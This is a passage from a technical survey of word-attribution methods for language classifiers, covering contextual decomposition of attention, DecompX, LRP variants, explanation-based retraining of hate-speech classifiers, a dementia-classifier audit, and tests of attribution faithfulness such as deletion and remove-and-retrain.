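3. Apply the softmax to the relevant scores alone. The results are the relevant weights, and the remainder is the actual weights minus these.
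4. Multiply the relevant weights by the relevant values and add up the products. The remainder is the head's output minus this sum.

Step 3 is the rule Kersten and colleagues used. In both versions of CD-T, the two parts add up exactly to the head's output.

The phrase "not worth" shows how far apart the two rules can be. Suppose one head in the first layer computes a new value at the position of "worth". All its vectors have length 1, there are no biases, and a positive output counts towards "positive". The query at "worth" is 1, and the other numbers, also invented, are:

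| | "not" | "worth" |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 2 | 0.5 |
| Attention score (query × key) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Attention weight | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| Value | −3 | 2 |
| Weight × value | −2.45 | 0.36 |

The head's output is −2.09. With whole weights, "worth" scores 0.36 and the remainder is −2.45.

With split weights, the relevant attention score of "worth" is still 0.5, because its query and key both come from "worth". The relevant attention score of "not" is 0, because its key contains nothing from "worth". The softmax of 0 and 0.5 gives "worth" a relevant weight of 0.622, so the word's score is 0.622 × 2 = 1.24, and the remainder is −3.33. The relevant weight is more than three times the actual weight of 0.182, because the rule does not account for "not" taking most of the attention.

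If "not" is the chosen word, it scores −2.45 with whole weights and −1.50 with split weights. With split weights, its relevant attention scores are all 0 because the query comes from "worth", so both tokens get a relevant weight of 0.5.

With whole weights, the two words' scores add up to the head's output, so there is no interaction between them. With split weights, the scores add up to −0.26, and the remaining −1.83 of the output is the interaction. The choice is similar for LSTM gates. The whole-weight rule resembles Jumelet and colleagues' main interaction set, which credits a phrase for content that other words help to let through. The split-weight rule resembles the 2018 rule, which assigns every product with the context to the remainder.

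Without biases, the split-weight rule runs the head on only the relevant parts. The score of 1.24 is what the head would output if a vector of zeros replaced "not". This keeps the context out of the score, but can misrepresent how the head handled the actual text. Suppose that in the first layer of a BERT classifier, the marker at the start of a 40-token triage note gives "seizing" an attention weight of 0.80. The marker's query contains nothing from "seizing", so all the relevant attention scores are 0 and "seizing" gets a relevant weight of 1/40. Its credit through this head is 32 times smaller than under the whole-weight rule, and would be just as small if the head had given the word almost no attention. In later layers, the marker's own vector contains some of "seizing", so the distortion may be smaller.

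### Word scores from the first version

The July 2024 paper tested word and phrase scores on two BERT classifiers. One labelled film reviews from SST-2 as positive or negative, with 92.4 per cent accuracy. The other sorted news articles from AGNews into world, sports, business, and science or technology, with 95.1 per cent accuracy.

Hsu and colleagues first listed the phrases with the highest scores in the SST-2 validation set. The single words included "fun" and "power" for positive sentiment and "awful" and "not" for negative. The longer phrases included "a beautiful madness" and "feels too formulaic and". The AGNews phrases fitted their topics equally well.

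These lists show little more than that the method isn't badly wrong. Many of the phrases contain a word that would be positive or negative in almost any context, so a linear classifier could have produced a similar list.

The second test followed Singh and colleagues' study of phrase trees. Eleven graduate students who had done research in machine learning saw explanations of two models and had to pick the more accurate model. The less accurate model was a copy of the original with some of its weights shuffled. Shuffling 5 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy to 60.9 per cent on SST-2, and shuffling 10 per cent lowered it to 66.7 per cent on AGNews. Each student made 24 choices, three for each combination of dataset and method. The methods were CD-T, LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and integrated gradients.

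The students chose the better model more often with CD-T than with LIME or SHAP, where their results were close to chance or slightly below it. With integrated gradients, they did about as well as with CD-T on film reviews and better on news. With only 33 answers per method and dataset, small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The choice should also have been easier than in Singh and colleagues' study, where the weakened film-review model was much more accurate than the one used here.

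The students then ranked the four explanations of each of ten predictions by how much each one increased their trust in the model. CD-T's average rank was 2.1, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.5. It did as well as integrated gradients or slightly better. All ten predictions were correct and came from the better model, so the ranks have the same weakness as those in Singh and colleagues' study. None of these tests removed the top-scored words to see whether BERT's output changed.

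The later paper's main experiments concern attention heads, not words. Across three tasks, Hsu and colleagues' method recovered the heads that researchers had previously identified by hand, with an average ROC AUC of 97 per cent (100 is perfect). It took seconds, whereas one older method took hours. It also needed fewer heads than a faster competing method to reproduce the full model's performance.

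These results support using the split-weight rule to find important heads. They don't show that it scores words accurately, and the 40-token example gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### Other ways to carry credit through attention

Several methods outside the CD family also divide a transformer's output among its input tokens, and they require the same choice about the attention weights.

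*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) used the whole-weight rule a year before CD-T. It stores a separate vector for each input token at every position and carries all of them through the network together, so it scores every token in one pass, whereas CD needs one pass per phrase. The attention step applies the actual weights to each vector. At layer normalisation, the method divides by the standard deviation of the complete vector, so the contribution (0.01, −0.01) from the earlier example becomes (0.005, −0.005) instead of (1, −1). The vectors continue through the final classification layers, and the resulting token scores add up to the logit.

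Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works in the opposite direction. It starts with the logit and passes credit back layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared three methods of this general kind:

- **LRP** treats the attention weights as constants, so all the credit goes through the values.
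- **ALTI-Logit** also treats the weights as constants. It traces the contributions of attention back to the input tokens, but not those of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.
- **AttnLRP** sends half of the credit through the values and half through the weights. It passes the second half back through the softmax and divides it equally between queries and keys. Some credit gets lost at the softmax.

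Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, introduced Unpack, which also works backwards. It first divides an attention head's credit among the tokens the head attended to, in proportion to attention weight times value. It then sends a third of each token's share through the value, a third through the key and a third through the query. The query's third goes to the attending position, so a word can get credit for directing attention to another word.

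Applied to the invented head for "not worth", the rules give these scores:

| Method | "worth" | "not" | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T of July 2024, DecompX, LRP, ALTI-Logit | 0.36 | −2.45 | 0 |
| Later CD-T | 1.24 | −1.50 | −1.83 |
| AttnLRP | 0.00 | −1.60 | −0.48 |
| Unpack | −0.45 | −1.64 | 0 |
| Occlusion with zero vectors | −0.59 | −3.33 | 1.83 |

(The figures for Unpack omit a safeguard that shrinks scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.)

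Unpack comes closest to occlusion for "worth" because it credits the word with a third of the negative content that its query drew from "not". Whole weights credit "worth" only for its own value.

### What the tests found

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT classifiers for four tasks. They measured comprehensiveness by masking the highest-scored tokens and averaging over a range of cut-offs. ALTI, a forerunner of ALTI-Logit, ignores the classification layers.

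| Task | DecompX | ALTI | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.627 | 0.416 | 0.340 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.703 | 0.515 | 0.579 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.453 | 0.355 | 0.381 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.612 | 0.469 | 0.445 |

DecompX outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on every task. Its performance fell more when the classification layers were left out of the calculation than when the biases or the feed-forward layers were. Earlier methods scored how much each token contributed to the marker's final vector, but not whether that contribution favoured the predicted class.

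This comparison is also the best available evidence for the attention rule in the first CD-T, which DecompX shares, although the two methods treat biases and activation functions differently. It doesn't show that DecompX beats occlusion, because the researchers did not test leave-one-out. They also left out LIME and SHAP, citing earlier findings that such methods were slow and unreliable.

Arras and colleagues used grammar as their standard. They collected 29,000 real sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and explained the difference between the two verbs' logits. The table shows the percentage of the sentences the model got right in which one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the verb's subject. "Gradient" is the size of the output's sensitivity to each token.

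| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

LRP and AttnLRP differ only in how they handle attention, so comparing them isolates the effect of following the attention weights. Following them helped on BERT and Llama but not on GPT-2, and a larger model from each family showed the same pattern. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. A verb's subject is a better standard than human sentiment labels, because grammar requires the verb to agree with it. But a model can choose the right verb form for other reasons, such as a nearby noun with the same number as the subject.

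Unpack's test used GPT-2 small and 300 sentences from the Pile, a large text collection. The test replaced the tokens' vectors with zeros, once starting with the most important token and once with the least important, and measured the area between the two probability curves. A larger area is better. Unpack scored 0.085, AttnLRP scored 0.066, and a variant of LRP that treats the weights as constants scored 0.049. Random rankings scored −0.001.

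Information Flow Routes, an older method that tracks the size of contributions through the network, reached 0.084. Its scores are never negative and do not depend on which output word is being explained. A method can therefore do well on this test without explaining why the model ranked one word above another.

The choice of output made a large difference in the same experiments. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and only 6 per cent of AttnLRP's rankings passed the test when it explained the raw logit, compared with 99 per cent when it explained the logit minus the average over the vocabulary.

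Unpack also assigns large contributions to parts of the first layer on every prompt, even those without the task under study. Its inventors therefore warn that a large contribution may not be causally necessary. They designed it for models that normalise vectors before each attention step, as GPT-2 does, and did not test it on BERT, which normalises them afterwards.

Jantsch and colleagues included sentiment in a comparison of methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their method, layer-wise target propagation, treats attention as AttnLRP does. They also tested DePass (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a forward method that uses whole attention weights, much like DecompX. The score is the area under the probability curve when only the top tokens are kept, minus the area when they are removed, so higher is better.

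| Method | Factual statements | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 30.2 |
| Attention weights in the last layer | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| DePass | 16.3 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 11.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | −0.5 |

Information Flow Routes nearly matched Unpack on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores here. DePass did worse than random on film reviews. In earlier tests on Llama 2 with short factual or name-completion prompts, Hong and colleagues had found it better than gradient and attention methods at identifying the tokens whose removal lowered the probability of a correct answer.

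DePass's failure on reviews may come from how it handles the feed-forward layers, rather than from keeping attention weights whole. It divides each unit's output in those layers among the input tokens with a softmax, so a token that contributed nothing to the unit still gets a share. In a review of several hundred tokens, these shares could add up to most of the credit.

Jantsch and colleagues also varied how much credit their method sends through each path. On the factual statements, token scores were most accurate when 50 to 70 per cent of the credit went through paths that carry content, such as the values, and the rest through paths that control it, such as queries and keys. For attention heads and single units, the best share for content was only about 20 per cent. The later CD-T looks for important heads, and a rule that works well for that may therefore not be the best for scoring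 words.

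## Using word scores to correct a classifier

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on the wrong words can use word scores to retrain it. The usual method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × (sum of score(w)² over the listed words w in the text)

The ordinary loss measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the correct labels. The developer lists the words that should not matter and chooses α, the weight of the penalty. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used this formula on classifiers that gave too much weight to words such as "Muslim" and "gay". *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) instead penalised the absolute difference between each contextual decomposition (CD) score and a target value, usually zero.

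### One training step

Suppose a training post contains the word "Muslim" and has the label "not hate". The penalty uses occlusion, and α is 0.1. With invented numbers, one step goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the post. It gives "hate" log-odds of 1.2, so the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^1.2) = 1.46.
2. Mask "Muslim" and run the classifier again. The log-odds are now −0.8, so the word's score is 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0.
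3. Add the penalty, 0.1 × 2.0² = 0.4. The total loss is 1.86.
4. Calculate how the total loss would change with each of the network's weights, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Step 4 works only if the score is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the weights. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, so it is differentiable whenever they are. The same is true of sampling and occlusion (SOC) scores, which average such differences over sampled neighbouring words, and of CD scores, which come from ordinary arithmetic in a forward pass. Scores that are themselves gradients require second derivatives, which take more computation. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) left KernelSHAP and DecompX out of their training experiments in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* because these methods are hard to differentiate.

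Only texts with a listed word need the extra runs. On the same graphics card, one pass through Kennedy and colleagues' training data took 5 minutes without a penalty, 13 minutes with an occlusion penalty and 20 minutes with an SOC penalty. They reduced the computation for SOC by drawing 5 samples per word in training instead of the 20 they used for analysis. Memory use rose by only 7 per cent.

On a small image classifier, Rieger and colleagues found that the CD penalty raised memory use from 0.027 to 0.068 gigabytes, compared with 0.046 for two gradient penalties, and made training almost four times slower. These measurements don't support their argument that CD penalties need less memory than gradient penalties and only slightly more than ordinary training. The researchers report that CD becomes more efficient when developers freeze a network's early layers and retrain only the last few.

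### Hate speech and group names

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The Gab training set had 24,353 posts, 2,027 of them hateful, and the Stormfront set had 7,896 sentences, 1,059 of them hateful. For Gab, they chose 25 words that refer to groups of people, including "jews", "black" and "women", from those that a linear classifier weighted most heavily. They used ten of these words for Stormfront.

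To measure overreaction, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 words (5,000 articles for the shorter list). They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive. Ordinary BERT trained on Gab flagged 22 per cent of the articles.

The simplest remedy is to delete the listed words from all training and test texts. The table compares deletion with the penalties. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten training runs.

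| Method | Gab: precision | Gab: recall | Gab: F1 | Gab: news articles flagged | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: news articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 7.7 |
| Names deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 7.5 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 10.6 | 53.8 | 4.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 16.8 | 55.6 | 6.1 |
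| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 9.9 | 55.0 | 4.6 |

On Gab, deleting the names and applying the stronger SOC penalty both cut false positives on news articles by more than half. But the classifier without names missed more hate speech, because a name can be part of what makes a post hateful. On Stormfront, deletion instead had slightly higher recall than the SOC penalties (57.0 against about 54.3 per cent). The drop in false positives there was smaller than the typical variation between runs of ordinary BERT.

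The averages imply that the classifier with the stronger penalty flagged about 400 of the 1,586 Gab test posts, compared with about 360 for ordinary BERT, so the penalty did not simply make it reluctant to flag posts. However, more of its flags were wrong, which means the improvement on news articles came with more false positives on Gab.

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that SOC did better than deletion because it averages away the effect of the surrounding words. Suppose a name raises the log-odds of "hate" by 2 next to an insult and lowers them by 2 in a neutral sentence. If SOC samples both kinds of context equally often, the average is 0 and there is no penalty. Occlusion scores the name in its actual context, giving +2 or −2, and squaring either score produces a penalty. An occlusion penalty therefore reduces the name's effect even when that effect depends on context, while an SOC penalty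 mainly reduces its average effect across contexts.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments with mixed results. On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty again raised F1 (from 60.1 to 64.2 per cent) and lowered the share of flagged articles (from 29.5 to 25.4 per cent), but the occlusion penalty lowered that share much more, to 9.8 per cent. On Stormfront, the classifier with the stronger SOC penalty flagged slightly more articles than ordinary BERT (9.1 against 8.1 per cent), though they count the Stormfront improvements as reproduced. On a new set of Twitter posts they added, precision rose from 49 per cent to 81 per cent with SOC and 85 per cent with occlusion.

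### Penalising contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues tested their CD penalty on film reviews in which they had planted misleading words. In the training set, each planted word appeared in reviews of only one sentiment. They then measured an LSTM's accuracy on test reviews without this bias.

| Planted words (positive / negative) | Share of the data affected | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CD penalty |
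|---|---|---|---|
| text / video | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| a / the | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| she / he | 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

(For "she" and "he", the accuracy covers only test reviews that contain one of these pronouns.)

These results are better evidence than a fall in the scores, because the LSTM's decisions improved on texts where the planted words didn't predict the label. But the paper gives no accuracy for an LSTM trained on the original reviews, so it isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy the penalty restored. The LSTM in the original CD experiments classified 87.2 per cent of reviews from the same collection correctly, which suggests that the penalty didn't restore all of it.

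The researchers also did not compare the penalty with deleting the planted words, which would have removed these shortcuts completely. A penalty is more useful when deletion is impossible or would destroy useful information. In another experiment, they gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. Penalising the CD scores of single pixels raised accuracy from 0.2 to only 31.0 per cent, and two gradient penalties never raised it above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

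### Whether a lower score means less dependence

A penalty can shrink a score without correcting the classifier's behaviour. In the training step above, the log-odds of "hate" were 1.2 with "Muslim" and −0.8 with the word masked. Lowering the first number to −0.8 would reduce the score to 0 and correct the mistake. Raising the second to 1.2 would also reduce the score to 0, but the classifier would still flag the post. The penalty encourages both changes equally. The ordinary loss favours the first change for this post, but it does not directly prevent the second because the masked text has no label of its own.

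A classifier can also switch to other words that carry the same information. Deleting or penalising "Muslim" doesn't stop it from using "mosque". Rieger and colleagues found this problem in a network trained to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly classified 47 per cent of black defendants and 22 per cent of white defendants as likely reoffenders. Without access to race, it still misclassified 44 and 23 per cent, because other features, such as age, differ between the two groups.

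They then used the penalty to increase the importance of race and its interactions, so that the network could account for these differences. The error rates fell to 39 and 20 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. A score near zero for a sensitive feature is therefore not always the right target, though using race in such a decision may be unacceptable for other reasons.

Their skin-cancer classifier shows another limit. Half of the harmless training images contained coloured patches, and training with a penalty made the network rely on them less. The network still used the rulers that doctors more often place beside cancerous lesions, because the penalty applied only to the shortcut that the researchers had listed.

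Kennedy and colleagues' scores show no such shift to at least two related words. After training with the SOC penalty, "mosques" fell 260 places in the ranking of words by average score and "muhammad" fell 635, although neither was on the list. Words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. But these rankings use the same kind of score that the penalty targeted, so they aren't independent evidence that the classifier changed.

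Tests on new texts provide that independent check, and the test on news articles supports the penalty on Gab. Kennedy and colleagues also trained classifiers on each of the two hate-speech datasets and tested them on the other. The stronger SOC penalty raised F1 from 53.8 to 56.8 per cent for classifiers trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, but lowered it from 42.8 to 39.2 per cent for those trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront.

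Wang and colleagues used a more direct test on online comments, replacing the group mentioned in a comment with another group and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class changed. For ordinary BERT, swapping racial groups changed this probability by 3.2 percentage points on average. Penalising the scores of group words, including occlusion scores, reduced this effect for race. It also consistently narrowed the differences between groups in false negatives (toxic comments the classifier missed), usually with little loss of accuracy.

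One measure can improve while the other worsens, so a developer needs both. When Wang and colleagues instead added training comments with the group names swapped, the average change after a racial swap fell to 0.5 points. But the gap in how often the classifier missed toxic comments mentioning black people and those mentioning white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

They also tested whether low scores identify the fairest of several classifiers. They ranked the classifiers by the average size of the scores for group words, and separately by the swap test, using the same validation comments for both. The swap test predicted fairness on new comments more consistently than any scoring method, and it usually takes less computation. Comparing scores before and after retraining is therefore a poor way to check whether the retraining worked.

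Within a single classifier, occlusion scores were useful for finding comments with large swap effects, even after training with a penalty. Attention scores became much less useful, especially when the penalty targeted attention. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to give sensitive words low scores while still making biased predictions.

Penalties can also improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, depending on the scoring method. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained sentiment classifiers on short film reviews so that the word scores matched the words people had marked as important. Accuracy on similar reviews stayed at about 94 per cent. Accuracy on longer film reviews from another dataset rose from 89.8 to 95.5 per cent with one gradient-based penalty, but fell to 74.7 per cent with one that used a separately trained scoring model.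 They did not test occlusion or CD.

### An audit of a dementia classifier

Before penalising a word, a developer needs to know whether the classifier depends on it. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, examined a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts of speech. The model reads a transcript followed by a sentence about the patient's diagnosis with a word missing, and predicts that word. On 48 test transcripts, half of them from people with dementia, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for each of two ordinary BERT classifiers, one of which also received the added sentence.

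The researchers scored the words with integrated gradients and averaged the results over five training runs. The words that counted most towards a prediction of dementia included "reach", "something" and "cookies", while "okay", "lid" and "curtains" counted against it. Many of these words come from the task, in which people describe a picture called the Cookie Theft, so a clinician would have little reason to treat them as symptoms.

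To check the scores, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde masked the words that counted most towards a prediction of dementia. The table shows the average fall in the predicted probability of dementia, in percentage points. A negative number means the probability rose.

| Classifier | Top 5% masked | Top 20% masked | Top 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank model | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| Ordinary BERT | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
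| Ordinary BERT with the added sentence | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

For the fill-in-the-blank model, the first two decreases were smaller than the variation between training runs. The effects were also small for the other two classifiers. The study reports no comparison with masking random words.

In a second test, the researchers restored masked words. Restoring the top half raised the probability of dementia by about 12 points for both ordinary classifiers but lowered it by 9 points for the fill-in-the-blank model. The paper's formulas for masking and restoring compute the same difference, so the two tests should give identical results. The second test must therefore have started from a different masked text, perhaps one with more words missing.

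A second scoring method, a version of SHAP applied to one of the five trained models, often disagreed with integrated gradients. The two methods agreed on the direction of only 11 of the 20 words that integrated gradients ranked highest for or against dementia, about as many as would be expected by chance. "Cookies" counted towards dementia under one method and against it under the other. A developer who penalised that word because of its integrated-gradients score might be correcting a dependence that the model doesn't have.

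## Testing whether the scores are faithful

When two methods disagree about a word, as they did about "cookies", we can't tell from the scores alone which method describes the model better. The usual way to decide is a deletion test, such as comprehensiveness or the deletion curve. This test is circular for occlusion, because the scores and the test both measure the effect of removing words.

### Judging removal by removal

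If a test removes only the top-scored word, comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-out score on the probability scale. Leave-one-out always ranks the word with the highest such score first, so no other method can score higher if the test removes words in the same way. In "not worth it", the top-ranked word is "not", which gives 0.75, the highest possible value. Leave-one-out would also come first on a classifier with random weights.

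A deletion test is informative for leave-one-out only when it removes several words at once, because the effects of removing single words may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Delaunay's deletion tests removed several words at once, and leave-one-out ranked last.

Arras and colleagues compared methods on an LSTM that grades film reviews, using 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words. From sentences that the LSTM graded correctly, they deleted up to three words, starting with the word that scored highest for the correct grade, and measured how much accuracy fell. From sentences that it graded wrongly, they deleted the lowest-scored words and measured how much accuracy rose. They set random deletion to 0 on their scale and deletion by occlusion scores to 100, because the test is circular for occlusion, which computes its scores by nearly the same procedure.

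| Method | Accuracy lost on correct sentences | Accuracy gained on wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability scale | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, logit scale | 96 | 50 |
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition (CD) | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Size of the gradient | 35 | −18 |

(This version of LRP gives no credit to the LSTM's gates.)

The two figures of 100 are true by definition. The 92 for CD is evidence of faithfulness, because CD never removes a word and could have done badly. The second column shows how closely a method's scores must match the test for the method to benefit from it. Occlusion on the logit scale differs from the reference method only in its scale but achieves half as much. The logit of one grade does not reflect how deleting a word affects the other four grades, and accuracy depends on all five.

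DeYoung and colleagues offered comprehensiveness and sufficiency as an initial set of metrics. For a given classifier and replacement, these metrics can show that removing one set of words lowers the output more than removing another. Comparing a ranking's results with those of random sets of the same size can also show whether the ranking contains any information about the classifier. CD, gradients and attention have no built-in advantage on these metrics, but occlusion does, so the metrics can't show that occlusion is more faithful than CD.

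The replacement for missing words also enters twice, once in the scores and once in the test. Suppose two words in a text have these effects on the probability (the numbers are invented):

| Replacement | Fall without the first word | Fall without the second word |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mask token | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Leave-one-out ranks the first word highest when it deletes words and the second word highest when it replaces them with the mask token. Each set of scores does better when the test removes words the same way, with the deletion scores ahead by 0.40 to 0.10 under deletion and the mask scores ahead by 0.30 to 0.15 under masking. Similarly, averaging over likely substitutes lost its lead when Pham and colleagues changed the test from replacing words with BERT's suggestions to deleting them.

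### Retraining after removal

Deletion tests have a second weakness, which affects every scoring method: the altered texts are out of distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy for images called remove-and-retrain:

1. Train a classifier and score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image, such as the top-scored 30 per cent of its pixels, with an average colour.
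3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after replacing the same share of pixels at random.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network had an accuracy of 76.7 per cent. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image cut this to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and more than four fifths of the original fall occurred because they were unlike the images the first network was trained on.

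Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show that testing a ranking without retraining the model can be misleading. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and they tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. They then applied the retraining method to gradients, integrated gradients and a related technique on photographs, and found them no better than random rankings. They did not test occlusion or CD.

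Remove-and-retrain fails when a text contains the same information twice. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a classifier relies on "great", a faithful method scores that word highest. But after the researcher masks "great", a retrained classifier can learn to use "liked", so accuracy stays high and the method appears unfaithful.

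Their recursive version recomputes the scores at every stage:

1. Train a classifier and score the words in every text.
2. Mask the top-scored 10 per cent of the words.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts, and use it to compute new scores.
4. Mask the next 10 per cent, keep the earlier masks, and repeat until no words remain.

Once "great" is gone, the new classifier has to use "liked", so a faithful method now scores "liked" highly and step 4 masks it.

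In patient records labelled for diabetes, redundant words can hide each other's importance. When Madsen and colleagues masked 10 tokens one at a time, retraining RoBERTa and recomputing integrated gradients after each, performance fell to 55 per cent. When they masked about 51 tokens in a single step, performance fell only to 65 per cent. On the same records, masking the tokens with the largest gradients lowered performance more than random masking did only in the recursive version, where the model is retrained and the scores are recomputed after each step.

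They summarise each experiment as the area between the performance curve for a scoring method and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the largest area possible. At zero or below, the method is no better than random. They compared four methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an LSTM with an attention layer. Neither occlusion nor CD was among them. Some of the results:

| Dataset and method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
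|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST): attention | 15.7 | – |
| Film reviews (SST): size of the gradient | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| Film reviews (SST): integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI): attention | 36.5 | – |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI): size of the gradient | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI): integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Artificial reading task (bAbI-3): attention | 77.7 | – |
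| Artificial reading task (bAbI-3): size of the gradient | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Artificial reading task (bAbI-3): integrated gradients | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients came first on film reviews and last on bAbI-3 with both networks. On SNLI it was worse than random for the LSTM and the best method for RoBERTa. The researchers conclude that they can't recommend any of the four methods in general.

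The main objection to all tests that retrain the model is that a retrained model is a different model. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining without certain inputs, the original model very likely used those inputs. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test can evaluate a type of network on a task, but not an individual trained classifier.

Retraining after words are removed measures what information remains in the data, whereas faithfulness concerns what the original classifier uses. Suppose a triage classifier uses only blood pressure, though the notes also mention clammy skin. Perfectly faithful scores would point to blood pressure, but a classifier retrained without it would use the clammy skin instead and lose little accuracy, so the scores would do badly on the test. Conversely, a ranking of words by how well they predict the label in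 the training data would probably do well, even though it ignores the classifier.

Madsen and colleagues later avoided the objection in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* by using a single classifier, trained on masked texts from the start, at every stage.

In both versions, the pattern of removals can also reveal the correct label, because that is the label the scores explain in these experiments. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, where it matters less, then any "bad" that remains is a sign of a positive review. A retrained classifier can learn this, which raises its accuracy. Madsen and colleagues saw such a rise with RoBERTa on bAbI-3 at 60 per cent masking. They argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias related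 to how blurred the heat maps are.

### Mixed documents and verbs

Researchers can avoid this circularity by building tests in which they already know where the important words should be. Poerner and colleagues shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time and classified each joined text. If the classifier labels a text "electronics", the scoring method gets a point when the word it scores highest for that label comes from a sentence about electronics.

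This avoids asking people which words matter. In the newsgroup posts that Poerner and colleagues used, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier may well use the name as evidence, but the human annotator didn't mark it.

The second test uses subject-verb agreement. A network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. When the network predicts correctly, the subject should get the highest score. This test evaluates the methods on unaltered sentences, though occlusion still has to alter them to compute its scores.

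Poerner and colleagues tested several forms of occlusion. They also tested cell decomposition, the forerunner of CD, but not CD itself, which was then new. The table shows the percentage of points each method won on the LSTMs.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 85 | 54 | 79 |
| Deleting seven-word windows | 91 | 77 | 66 |
| Zero vector for one word | 74 | 60 | 86 |
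| Zero vectors for seven-word windows | 93 | 74 | 63 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 |
| LRP | 91 | 79 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 |

(LIMSSE is a variant of LIME that fits its linear formula to short extracts from the text. The random figure for Yelp is high because there are only two classes, and the predicted class usually has more of the ten sentences.)

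The best form of occlusion depends on the test. Seven-word windows help in mixed documents, where several words support the same class and deleting one changes little. In the verb test, windows remove the subject together with its neighbours, which makes the subject harder to single out. They did no better there than always choosing the last word before the verb, which would score 66 per cent. For single words, deletion beat zero vectors on Yelp but lost to them on verbs, perhaps because a zero vector keeps the word's position and so disturbs the grammar less.

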